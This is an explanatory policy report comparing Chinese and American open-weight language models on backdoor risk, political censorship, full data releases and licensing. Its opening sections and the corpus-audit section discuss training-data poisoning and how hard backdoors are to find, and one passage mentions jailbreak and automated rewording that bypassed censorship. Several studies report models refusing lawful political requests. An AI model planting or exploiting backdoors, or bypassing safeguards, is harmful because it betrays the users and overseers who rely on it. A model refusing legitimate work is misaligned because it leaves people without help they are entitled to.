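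No one has publicly shown a state-planted backdoor in a Chinese model. Moolenaar referred to "hidden vulnerabilities" but did not identify a backdoor. The House committees' report has a classified annex, which outsiders cannot assess. The lack of a known case is only weakly reassuring, since a well-made backdoor would be hard to find. Chinese law also obliges companies to cooperate with state intelligence work.

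Open weights are a poor place to hide a backdoor, because thousands of researchers can study the same copy indefinitely and the developer cannot withdraw it. If anyone found one, customers abroad would have reason to distrust every Chinese model, which would undo the growth in adoption that Beijing is trying to encourage. A government might still think the risk worthwhile for a single valuable target, so the danger is greater for a defence contractor or a power company than for a business that sorts customer messages.

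Limiting what a model can do reduces the damage a backdoor could cause, even if no one finds its trigger. DoorDash says it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and relies on several overlapping guardrails. A model that can change software on its own has many more ways to cause harm than one that can only suggest text for a person to check. For the most sensitive systems, where a single failure could be disastrous, excluding models from a hostile state is a reasonable precaution even without a known backdoor. An American replacement would remove the worry about Beijing's orders, but if its developer published only the weights, outsiders still could not search its training data for poisoned documents.

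## Political content and American values in models

Political restrictions in a Chinese model are easier to find than a hidden backdoor would be, because anyone can ask the model about Taiwan. Advocates of American open models argue that products built on Chinese weights will spread these restrictions around the world. The AI Action Plan calls instead for open models "founded on American values".

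### What "American values" could mean

In this debate, "American values" and "democratic rails" could each refer to the law a developer must obey, the answers its models give, or openness.

The legal meaning of "American values" is the clearest. DeepSeek's model "covertly censors and manipulates information pursuant to Chinese law", according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *DeepSeek Unmasked*, and no American law makes developers teach their models an official line. The US federal government seems to mean the answers models give when it calls in the Action Plan for AI built "with freedom of speech and expression in mind". Openness could also count as an American value, since anyone who has a model's weights can study and change it without asking permission.

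A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is an American model with open weights, but it refused all five of the testers' requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping, according to *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026). It said in one refusal that criticising leaders could be "sensitive or illegal" in China. DeepSeek R1 fails on law and on answers, but its weights are open, unlike those of OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models. R1 1776, Perplexity's retrained version, does better on answers even though most of its training happened in China.

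### How Chinese content rules reach the weights

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before launch, as Pan and Xu explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*.

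*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from CEIAS, a research institute in Slovakia, describes the test. The company submits 2,000 questions covering politics and other risks, and its model must respond acceptably to at least 90% of them, either by refusing or by staying within approved limits. The model may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions. The company must also keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords.

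A company could meet some of these requirements with a filter in front of the model. But the rules also call for developers to retrain models that produce illegal content and to use lawful training data. During a 2025 campaign by the internet regulator, the company BaiChuan stopped using data sources that officials considered questionable. The rules apply to services for the Chinese public, not to files on Hugging Face, but a company that trains one model for all its markets will publish the same weights abroad.

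DeepSeek's models became more restrictive as the company became famous. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) uses data from SpeechMap, a non-profit that put 50 sensitive questions to successive models. In Chinese, V3 gave complete answers to 52% of them in December 2024, R1 to 30% a month later, and R1-0528 to 2% in May 2025. English answers stayed relatively open. During this period, DeepSeek's chief executive met China's premier and attended a symposium with Xi, and 72 local governments began adapting its models. China Media Project thinks this attention brought tighter control. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but any requests officials made to the company are not public.

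### What the tests found

CAISI asked models 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. It then counted the misleading Communist Party narratives in their answers. NIST announced that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these narratives as American models did. The rates that TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives for DeepSeek V3.1 were fairly low.

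Academic researchers have mostly measured refusals. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked models to help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They varied only the city names and the word for the government in each request.

| What the researchers measured | Chinese models | American models | Source |
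|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading party narratives repeated | 5% in English, 12% in Chinese (DeepSeek V3.1) | 2–3% | TechRepublic |
| Questions about Chinese politics refused, in Chinese | 10–60% | 0–3% | Pan and Xu |
| Requests about political activity in China refused, in English | 86.1% | 22.9% | Liu and colleagues |
| The same requests refused when set in a foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0% | Liu and colleagues |

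The last two rows are the strongest evidence, because a generally cautious model would refuse requests about other countries as often as requests about China. Kimi, for example, gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but refused to help with the same petition in a Chinese one. Chinese and American models differ clearly on China, but on a separate set of harmful political requests, Liu and colleagues found no reliable sign that the Chinese models were stricter overall.

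The refusals also follow an old pattern in Chinese censorship, which targets organising more than criticism. The Chinese models refused 54% of requests to mobilise people in support of a government, and 42% of requests that only criticised one. The researchers then asked the four Chinese models to classify these requests instead of helping with them. One refused to classify some of them, and the other three recognised that 95% of the purely critical requests did not try to organise anyone. The models still refused to help with many of those requests, perhaps because a developer risks more from a forbidden answer than from an unnecessary refusal.

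False answers can be harder for users to notice than refusals. In a study by Pan and Xu, one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's answers in that study were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. Some of these errors could come from a simple lack of knowledge, but the gap between Chinese and other models narrowed on less sensitive subjects.

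Language makes a large difference in most tests. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking went along with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and hardly any in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI used a larger set of questions than it had for DeepSeek V3.1, so the two models' scores are not comparable. Liu and colleagues found that the models dodged questions in Chinese more often than they refused them. Dodges made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English, so an English-only count of refusals would miss much of the censorship.

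Two audits found less difference between languages. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots gave almost identical answers in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin. *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit* (Lin and Sadeghi, 2025) reports that five chatbots failed to give accurate information 60% of the time when prompted with pro-Beijing falsehoods in English and Mandarin. Both audits tested finished chatbots, which may behave differently from the weights alone.

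### Downloaded weights and hosted services

DeepSeek's official app has filters that monitor the conversation and can interrupt or overwrite an answer, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). A company that runs the weights itself avoids those filters.

*R1dacted* (2025) examined R1 outside the app and collected more than 10,000 prompts that the model censored. The censorship persisted across languages and carried over imperfectly to models distilled from R1. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models answer questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, takes this as a sign that the censorship comes from DeepSeek's training choices and not only from a filter on its service. However, a simple jailbreak prompt bypassed most of the censorship.

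Most of the other figures come from hosted models. Pan and Xu used paid interfaces, and Liu and colleagues counted blocks by a company's filter as refusals. CEIAS used OpenRouter, where a host may add its own instructions. An American company that runs Kimi on its own servers might therefore see less censorship than these studies report, but nobody has measured the difference.

### What further training can remove

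Perplexity fine-tuned R1 on factual answers to questions the model had suppressed. Other groups have edited or removed the weights most associated with censorship. *Six misconceptions about large language models* reports that both approaches reduce political refusals and largely preserve the model's other abilities. They can work because the model has often already learned the answer, as DeepSeek's fuller replies in English suggest. Without retraining, Liu and colleagues used an automated search for new wordings to get Chinese models to help with 74.5% of the English requests the models had at first refused.

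Refusals are easier to remove than slanted answers. A developer can collect the questions a model refuses and train on those, but an answer that leaves out an important fact looks normal to anyone who doesn't know the fact. Researchers who fine-tuned censored Qwen3 models on general examples of honesty made them more truthful but did not eliminate the false answers. Such training also can't bring out facts the model never learned, and Pan and Xu note that decades of censorship have left little about protests in the Chinese text that developers collect.

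Someone also has to decide what the correct answers are. Users of R1 1776 rely on Perplexity's judgement about Chinese history instead of DeepSeek's, though most of them would probably prefer that.

### Where the slant reaches products

The slant should matter little for most commercial uses, such as a shop using Qwen to handle refunds. A coding assistant seldom discusses politics, although CrowdStrike found that politically sensitive words could make DeepSeek's code less secure. CEIAS asked four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories. The models gave clear answers on food, geography, education and most economic subjects, except when the questions were about Taiwan.

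Travel companies have more reason to check models for political content. DeepSeek refused to advise Pan and Xu on visiting a section of the Great Wall, possibly because inscriptions nearby praise Mao. When CEIAS asked Qwen about Taiwan's cuisine, the model began by saying that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. That would embarrass a booking service with Taiwanese customers, even if the model's other answers were good.

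The slant matters most in news, teaching and policy research. On the ten most sensitive topics in the CEIAS test, Chinese official material replaced much of the answer 24% of the time in English and 59% in Mandarin, even when the question was about another country. When CEIAS asked Kimi K2.5 how Australia viewed the international order, for example, most of the answer was about China's peaceful development. These figures are rough, because CEIAS ran each question once and had Claude score the answers. Qwen, the model family most developers build on, did much better than Kimi and DeepSeek on topics other than Taiwan, and equally well in both languages.

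A company that tests for the problem in its own use may therefore often find none. China Media Project expects many developers not to care about the restrictions as long as they affect only Chinese subjects or the Chinese language. If so, slant alone will not persuade many businesses to switch to American models, though a school system or a newspaper has good reason to.

### Political demands on American models

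American developers face political demands too. On 23 July 2025, the day the Action Plan came out, President Trump signed an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma that models must not favour, and its examples of that dogma include systemic racism and unconscious bias. Many Americans regard these as facts about their society, so a model that avoided them would not seem neutral to everyone.

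The order is far weaker than the Chinese rules. It covers only government purchases, and a company that dislikes its terms can sell to someone else, whereas a Chinese company cannot launch a public chatbot without passing the assessment. But the order's influence could spread in the same way, because a developer that adjusts a model to win federal contracts may sell or publish the same version to everyone.

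American models also reproduce some of Beijing's restrictions without any order to do so. The Oversight Board, the independent body that Meta set up to review its decisions, tested ten models, nearly all of them American, in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (July 2026). The models refused 34% of requests for political criticism of countries that restrict speech and 14% of those for criticism of freer countries, Osmonbekov reports. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none, so developers can avoid the problem.

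Some other slant comes from the training data. Osmonbekov also describes a study in Nature which found that American models gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English 69% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. In the same study, Llama 2 gave answers more favourable to Beijing in nearly 80% of comparisons after further training on 6,400 examples of news scripted by the Chinese state. Chinese state media is common in Chinese-language text on the web, so an American open model could repeat some of the party's line to Chinese speakers even though its developer answers only to American law.

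Chinese commentators object to this framing. *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026), an editorial in the Communist Party-owned Global Times, accuses Washington of "politicizing open-source AI". It says Congress applies a double standard by promoting American open models while requiring regular announcements about the risks of foreign ones. The complaint has some basis, since the Action Plan orders tests only for the Chinese government's talking points. But the editorial does not mention that Beijing began regulating the political content of models two years before the Action Plan.

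Other governments may want neither country's values. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) argues that the plan treats the rest of the world as a market, and notes that the EU, India, Canada and Brazil have begun trying to depend less on both Chinese and American technology. American models don't guarantee free speech for these governments' citizens either. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick refused most or all requests for flyers criticising Thailand's king, and Gemini's reasoning cited laws against insulting the monarchy. A Thai exile would be better served by a model that she or someone she trusts could retrain, whichever country it came from.

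## Fully open models compared with weights-only releases

Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to answer questions that its developer trained it to avoid. But the weights don't show which documents taught it to avoid them, or whether its training data contained test questions or planted text. Some American researchers therefore want developers to publish the data and code as well. A few institutions do, and the main American one is the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle, which makes the Olmo models. Olmo performs nearly as well as Chinese models of its size, but in 2026 Ai2 lost many of the people who built Olmo.

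### What each part of a release allows

The European Open Source AI Index records how open each model is, listing its weights, data, code and documentation separately. The finished weights are enough to run a model and fine-tune it. Researchers who also have the base version can try a different way of teaching it to follow instructions. Training code lets them rerun the developer's method, which a written report seldom describes in full. With the training data, they can search for a particular text, or remove some documents and retrain to see what changes. They can use intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, to find out when a model acquired an ability, or resume training from any of them with a different recipe.

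A developer can publish very little and still license what it publishes for almost any use. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reports that businesses with more than $20 million in annual revenue must sign a separate agreement with Meta before they sell access to Muse Spark Open. DeepSeek's licence has no such limit. Meta's rule mainly affects cloud and hosting companies, whose competition makes open models cheap.

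OpenAI released gpt-oss under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but it published neither a base version nor the training data. Alibaba has released base versions of many Qwen models, also without the data. Nvidia publishes the training recipes for its Nemotron models and whatever data it has the right to redistribute, but outsiders can't search the rest. Ai2 publishes the weights, code, data, training logs and checkpoints of Olmo.

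### Whether open source requires the data

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It requires developers to release the weights and the complete code for training and running the system, on terms that let anyone use, study, change and share it. Developers can withhold the training data, but they must describe all of it, explain how they selected and processed it, and say where others can get the parts that are public or for sale. The description must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

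The organisation settled on this compromise because developers can't always share data lawfully. A hospital that trains a model on patients' records could describe the records but not publish them. Critics such as the Software Freedom Conservancy, an American charity that supports free software, replied that nobody can properly study or reproduce a system without its data. Meta objected for the opposite reason, since it had long called Llama open source while restricting its use.

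Muse Spark Open's licence is enough to rule it out under this definition, and gpt-oss and Qwen do not qualify because they come without training code or a full account of the data. Even a model that qualified might be no easier to check for planted text, since an attacker's documents would be somewhere among the sources the developer described.

American policy largely ignores the distinction between fully open models and weights-only releases. The AI Action Plan covers open-source and open-weight AI in a single section, and the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* summarises that section without objection.

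### What Ai2 publishes with Olmo

*OLMo* (2024) describes Ai2's first release, which included the whole training corpus, tools for finding what data the model had seen at each step, and more than 500 checkpoints. Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025 in sizes of 7 billion and 32 billion weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) explains its training.

Ai2 first trained the base models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on another 100 billion tokens with more mathematics, code and general-knowledge questions. The last stage used 50 or 100 billion tokens, including many long scientific papers, to help the models handle long documents. From these base models, Ai2 made one version that reasons at length before answering and another that answers directly. Anyone can download the data for every stage, along with the 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text from which Ai2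 chose the first mix. People with less computing power can use a sample of 150 billion tokens.

The larger Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 an hour for each chip and excluding salaries and earlier experiments. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) gives an internal estimate that exploratory work can take up 82% of a training effort. If that were true of Olmo 3, computing for the whole project would have cost about $15 million.

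Ai2 designed one version, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, for the kind of experiment behind the dispute over Qwen's memorised test problems. Ai2 applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, after removing practice problems that overlapped with the earlier training data. If random rewards improved Olmo's scores, a researcher could search the training data to check whether memorisation explained the improvement.

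The table gives Ai2's own scores, out of 100, for its most advanced version and three rivals of similar size.

| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 VL 32B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 78.1 | 70.9 | 78.8 | 22.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.3 | 90.2 | 84.8 | 39.0 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 57.5 | 67.3 | 67.4 | 45.0 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 68.1 | 37.3 | 55.1 | 31.3 |

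Olmo beat Qwen3 32B on seven of the 16 tests that Ettinger and colleagues report and lost on the other nine, two of them by less than a point. Olmo was trained on about a sixth as much text. Gemma's low mathematics score is a less useful comparison, because Google did not train Gemma to reason at length. Qwen3 was about seven months old by then, so Ai2 had nearly caught up with a model that Alibaba was already replacing.

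Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, suggested in Interconnects' *Olmo 3* (2025) that the 32-billion-weight base model might be the most influential part of the release, because Alibaba had not published a base version of Qwen3 32B.

Since then Ai2 has released mainly research tools and smaller models. Olmo Hybrid, from early 2026, adds a different kind of layer to the usual Transformer design, and Ai2 reports that it outscored Olmo 3 in every main area after the second stage of training. In some cases it needed about half as much data. Ai2 (2026) published its weights, checkpoints and training code. On 30 November Ai2 released Olmicro, five models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion weights that share a design and training recipe, so researchers can compare how abilities develop at different sizes. In October Ai2 published code for training much larger models, but it did not announce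 a large model of its own between August and November.

### Fully open models from Stanford, Switzerland and Abu Dhabi

Marin, a project at Stanford University, publishes its experiments as it runs them, including failed ones. Two universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released Apertus, the Swiss national model, with the national supercomputing centre in September 2025. They trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages and left out websites that had opted out of AI training. In Ai2's tests, Apertus with 70 billion weights scored 70.2 on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, while the smaller Olmo 3.1 scored 86.4. Ettinger and colleagues also found that Olmo 3's base models outperformed those of Marin and Apertus.

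The largest fully open models come from Abu Dhabi, according to the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI, 2026). Its Institute of Foundation Models launched K2 Horizon, a family of six models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion weights, on 3 September 2026. K2 Horizon is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. Reuters reported that the release included the training data and code (*Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, CNA). However, the page for the largest model, *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, said that the data, code and intermediate checkpoints were still to come. Cornelißen (2026), in *K2 Horizon*, noted a day after the launch that the data was missing. By mid-November, Xing (2026), in *K2-Horizon*, listed all three as published.

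Four of the models share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, nearly four times as large as Olmo 3's. Xing writes that the institute also generated roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pretraining and documented how.

K2 Horizon, a fully open model from Abu Dhabi, complicates the argument for American models. American scientists who want to know what data a model was trained on can use it, so full openness gives them no reason to prefer an American model. Those who worry about political influence or continued supply might still prefer one.

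### Ai2's award and its losses in 2026

In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia awarded Ai2 $152 million over five years to build open models for science. Nvidia contributed $77 million and the foundation about $75 million. GeekWire describes the award as part of the AI Action Plan. The computing cluster funded by the award began operating in May 2026.

By then Ai2 had lost many senior people. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, announced in March that he was leaving and soon joined Microsoft. GeekWire reports that Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led the Olmo project and helped lead the work under the award, went with him. It also reports that at least ten former Ai2 staff had joined Microsoft by May, and names six other researchers among them. All six are among the 30 core contributors to Olmo 3.

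Ai2's board chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". He questioned whether charitable money was best spent trying to keep up with companies that invest billions. Ai2's main funder, a $3.1 billion foundation planned by the late Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, was also changing its approach. GeekWire's sources expected it to consider individual proposals instead of giving Ai2 a general annual budget, and to favour applied work over open general-purpose models. The foundation said Ai2's mission remained the same.

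Ai2 still has the award, and Noah Smith, who leads it, has stayed. Iz Beltagy, a member of the original Olmo team, has returned to lead its research. Some of the new money is for applied science, though. In November, Google gave Ai2 about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to develop a climate model (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*).

Lambert, who also left Ai2, writes in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that fully open recipes for the later stages of training are "about as far behind as they ever have been" and falling further behind. He never got another large project of that kind started at Ai2 after Olmo 3. He was more hopeful about the models' use because he had met many graduate students at a leading university who were building on Olmo.

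### What a published corpus can reveal

Advocates of fully open models argue that without a model's training data, nobody can properly check whether it was trained on test questions or planted text. They are mostly right about test questions, because the searcher already has the wording and can use an index of the corpus to find exact matches quickly. Ai2's OlmoTrace tool finds training documents with the same wording as a model's answer (Ai2, 2025). However, a matching document may not have caused the answer, and a search for exact wording misses translated or rephrased questions.

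Planted text is much harder to find, because the searcher doesn't know what it says. A corpus of 6 trillion tokens would hold 6 billion documents if they averaged 1,000 tokens each, and 250 poisoned documents may be enough to create a backdoor. If a program flagged every poisoned document and only one in 10,000 harmless ones, people would still have to read about 600,000 harmless documents to find the 250. The corpus becomes more useful after someone notices strange behaviour in a model, since investigators can then search for the words that trigger it.

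A published corpus doesn't prove that the model was trained only on that data. A dishonest developer could publish clean data and secretly train on a few hundred extra documents. Retraining the larger Olmo 3 model to check would cost millions of dollars, and even two runs on the same data would usually produce slightly different weights, because chips running in parallel don't always add numbers in the same order.

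Checkpoints let an auditor test a developer's account of its training data with less compute than repeating the full run. Ai2 saved the first Olmo's weights every 1,000 steps and published tools for reconstructing the order of the data. An auditor could start from one checkpoint, train on the data for the next 1,000 steps and compare the result with the next checkpoint. With more than 500 checkpoints, each comparison would take about a five-hundredth of the compute used for the full run. This would probably expose a developer who had used a very different corpus. It might miss a few hundred extra documents, because their effect could be smaller than the normal variation between runs. The auditor would also have to test every interval to be sure of covering the one in which those documents were used.

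A full release helps researchers much more than it improves security. It makes cheating harder, but a power company using the model would still need to limit what it could do.

### What a full release costs the developer

Copyright is the most obvious risk of publishing training data. Authors who sued Meta in 2023 relied on its paper about the first Llama, which named a collection containing pirated books among the model's sources. A developer that publishes its whole corpus gives every author the same kind of evidence. Ai2 says its openness helps researchers study how models reuse human-written text, but an author's lawyers could search the data in the same way. Developers can avoid some of this risk by leaving out disputed material, as the Swiss did with websites that opted out, but this leaves them with less high-quality text to train on.

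Publishing also helps competitors. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, says that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. He expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and welcomes it. But competitors who have only the weights must still work out how to make the next model, whereas data and code would show them much of the method. Ai2 presents this as an advantage, because other laboratories can avoid repeating its costly experiments. Those laboratories include Alibaba and Moonshot, so full openness advances open science but works against the aim of keeping ahead of China.

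Fully open models have usually been weaker than the best weights-only ones, but this may be more because of limited funding than because of openness. The makers of K2 Horizon claim that its largest model matches or beats open-weight models up to 2.6 times its size on tests of AI agents. If independent testers confirm this, that would show that a well-funded laboratory can publish its data and still compete.

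### Whether present budgets can pay for both aims

Ai2's budget is far below what the ATOM Project thinks necessary. At the $2 per chip-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume, the 10,000 chips that Lambert wants for a single laboratory would cost about $175 million a year. Ai2's entire five-year award would pay for about ten months of that, with nothing left for staff, so Ai2 cannot produce a rival to Kimi K3 with this money.

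Fully open development can produce good models of the sizes that universities use, which is most of what the research argument requires. The ATOM manifesto in Interconnects calls for two kinds of model: the most capable ones, and families in many sizes. It describes releasing the training data as the best outcome but does not require it. Nathan Lambert, who wrote the manifesto, now has more modest plans. He wants to train medium-sized open models for specific tasks, where they could be much cheaper than the most advanced systems.

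Publishing training data would do little to win back the companies that told Congress why they chose Chinese models, because they cared about cost and flexibility. A developer competing for their business therefore has good reason to release only the weights. The government could pay for a fully open family of research models and leave companies to compete with weights-only ones. This would cost far less than asking one laboratory to do both, but most businesses would then be running models whose training data only the developer could search.

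## Whether supplying free weights gives a country influence

A company that downloads Qwen can't inspect its training data, but it can keep running the model whatever Alibaba or Beijing later decides. This is a problem for the broadest claim in the third premise, that the country supplying the world's open models gains influence over the countries that use them. OpenAI expects that country to shape global standards. The chairmen of the two House committees warn that depending on a cheap model can become costly. Both assume that a supplier keeps some power over its users after giving the weights away.

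Chinese commentators deny this. In Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash*, Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies replies that companies can download the weights and host them themselves. He is right about the copy a company already has, but the developer still controls five other things:

- the next version, which it can delay, restrict or keep closed
- the licence, which sets who may build a business on the model
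- its own hosted service, including the price
- technical support
- the chips for which it designs the model

### Licences for large customers

Chinese developers began tightening their licences in 2026. The table draws on a comparison in Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), from a Chinese business site.

| Model | Who needs a separate agreement |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.3-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B | Nobody (MIT or Apache 2.0 licence) |
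| MiniMax M3 | Companies whose product earns more than $20 million a year |
| Kimi K3 | Companies that sell access to models and have total revenue above $20 million in any 12 months |
| Qwen3.8-Max | The same kind of company, and makers of coding or office assistants, above $50 million |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Companies in either of those businesses, whatever their revenue |

Moonshot counts a company's whole revenue, not only what it earns from Kimi. A start-up that makes $19 million a year from hosting models needs no agreement, while a cloud company with billions in revenue needs one as soon as it offers K3. Use inside a company is free. The definition also excludes finished products with the model built in and services that only relay requests to another host, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. Alibaba's terms for Qwen3.8-Max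 are broader and also protect its own coding and office products, Qoder and QwenWork. A large company whose only AI product was a coding tool could build on K3 without asking Moonshot, but would have to negotiate with Alibaba to use Qwen3.8-Max.

These terms do give Chinese companies leverage over American ones, mainly cloud and hosting firms. DigitalOcean, an American cloud company, has confirmed a commercial agreement with Moonshot. In August Moonshot was also in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and reportedly wanted up to 30% of their revenue from K3. A host that dislikes such terms can offer DeepSeek V4 Pro instead, so the leverage lasts only while the restricted model is clearly better. MiniMax banned all unapproved commercial use of its M2.7 model in April 2026 and relaxed the rule two months later with M3.

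A licence can also exclude whole countries. The licence for MiniMax's video model H3 bars users in the United States, the European Union, Britain and South Korea unless they get permission. MiniMax attributes the American exclusion to a copyright lawsuit by Hollywood studios and the others mainly to changing regulations. Such a clause could also serve a political purpose, though a developer would have to enforce it through foreign courts.

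Graham and Xu point out in *Kimi's Tightrope* that the new licences also expose Chinese developers to pressure. Before K3, an American host could download a Kimi model and sell access to it without dealing with Moonshot. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that courts might not let the government prohibit this, because a download could count as a transfer of information. A host with a contract, however, is plainly doing business with Moonshot, and Washington could block that transaction under the Commerce Department's rules on technology from foreign adversaries or forbid it by putting Moonshot on a sanctions list. The American government can therefore interfere more easily as a Chinese developer earns more from its weights abroad.

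### Beijing's power over the next version

Large users of earlier Kimi models had to display the model's name but did not have to sign a deal. A developer can therefore change the terms with each release, and the Chinese state is gaining influence over releases too. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in the summer of 2026 to discuss limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including open ones. Sources said any limits might apply only to future models. In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system, with a simple filing for basic open-source tools, security reviews for more advanced ones, and a ban on publishing the most sensitive.

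On 16 October the ministry published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) explains that a model's core technology, including its weights, would need a licence if the model used 10²⁶ or more calculations, had at least 2 trillion weights, or ranked among the world's leading models. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max both exceed the size limit, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. The draft would also ban the export of models trained on what China classes as core data.

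One requirement took effect immediately. Chinese companies must now register before they license the listed technologies, including weights, for use abroad. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* finds no precedent for imposing such a requirement while the list was still a draft. The rule has not stopped releases so far. According to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), a social media account linked to state television said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered for open release and overseas licensing. The ministry also plans automatic licences for open-source exports, but the Chinese law firm warned in mid-November that companies could not yet rely on this because the final rules had not appeared.

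Beijing is therefore close to having a legal way to keep a future Qwen or Kimi from foreign users. But cutting them off would take time to have an effect. ChinaTalk notes that Beijing has recently used the control list for technologies in which China dominates world production, such as rare earth processing. A factory that can't get rare earth magnets has to stop once its stock runs out, but a company that can't get the next Qwen can keep using the current one and has months to try models from Google, OpenAI or Mistral. University groups would feel the loss sooner, since their work depends on recent base models. Cutting off some foreign customers would also give the rest a reason to look elsewhere.

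The draft would exempt access through websites, apps and paid interfaces, which a supplier can withdraw overnight, and the ministry focuses most on exports it can't take back.

### Hosting, support and chips

On 13 August DeepSeek published new V4 Pro weights under the MIT licence. The same day it raised the peak price of its own hosted service from 6 to 27 yuan per million output tokens. According to leaked notes of an investor meeting cited by Huxiu, DeepSeek's founder said that other hosts could not match its costs, but the 350% price rise makes it easier for them to compete. Zhipu raised its prices by 83% in the first quarter of 2026, and use of its service still grew by 400%. Developers of open models can evidently charge more when their service is good, but their customers can move to another host and keep the same model, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers can't do.

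Leaving is harder with the largest models. Few organisations can run Kimi K3 themselves, so most people will use it through Moonshot or a host that has signed Moonshot's agreement, according to Herald Business' *Kimi K3 is open-source, but most users will still pay*. In September Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion weights. If the best open models keep growing, more users will need a host and be affected by the developer's terms for hosts.

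Support from a model's developer matters less to a business running a small model itself than to a hosting company. DigitalOcean's agreement covers help with running K3 efficiently and early access to Moonshot's next model. Both are valuable to a company that competes with other hosts on speed and price, but a retailer running a small Qwen model on its own server doesn't need them.

When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, warned that Chinese firms could dominate with open models optimised for Huawei's chips, Axios' *OpenAI's new models reshape the race with China* reports. A developer can optimise a model for a chip by storing the weights in a number format that the chip handles well, sizing the model to fit the chip's memory and writing fast software for it. The model would still run on other chips, perhaps more slowly or at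 greater cost. If the difference were large enough, a foreign government that had settled on Chinese models might buy Chinese hardware.

There is little sign of this yet. Moonshot wants the American cloud companies to offer K3 in their own data centres, which do not run on Huawei chips. It also stopped accepting new subscribers two days after unveiling K3 because it did not have enough chips, 김 reports in *중 AI 키미, 오픈소스지만…대부분 사용자는 유료 이용*. If China's leading laboratories are short of chips, Huawei probably has few to spare for export. Levie's warning could still come true. Huawei presented a new system for training large models in July 2026, and Nvidia has told investors that its exclusion from China's data-centre market helped its competitors gain developers and customers, as InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports. Hardware would give China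 much more lasting influence than weights do, because replacing the chips in a country's data centres is harder than downloading a different model.

### How hard it is to switch

Removing Huawei's and ZTE's equipment from American networks took years. DoorDash expected to need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in its systems and almost no time to replace most of the others.

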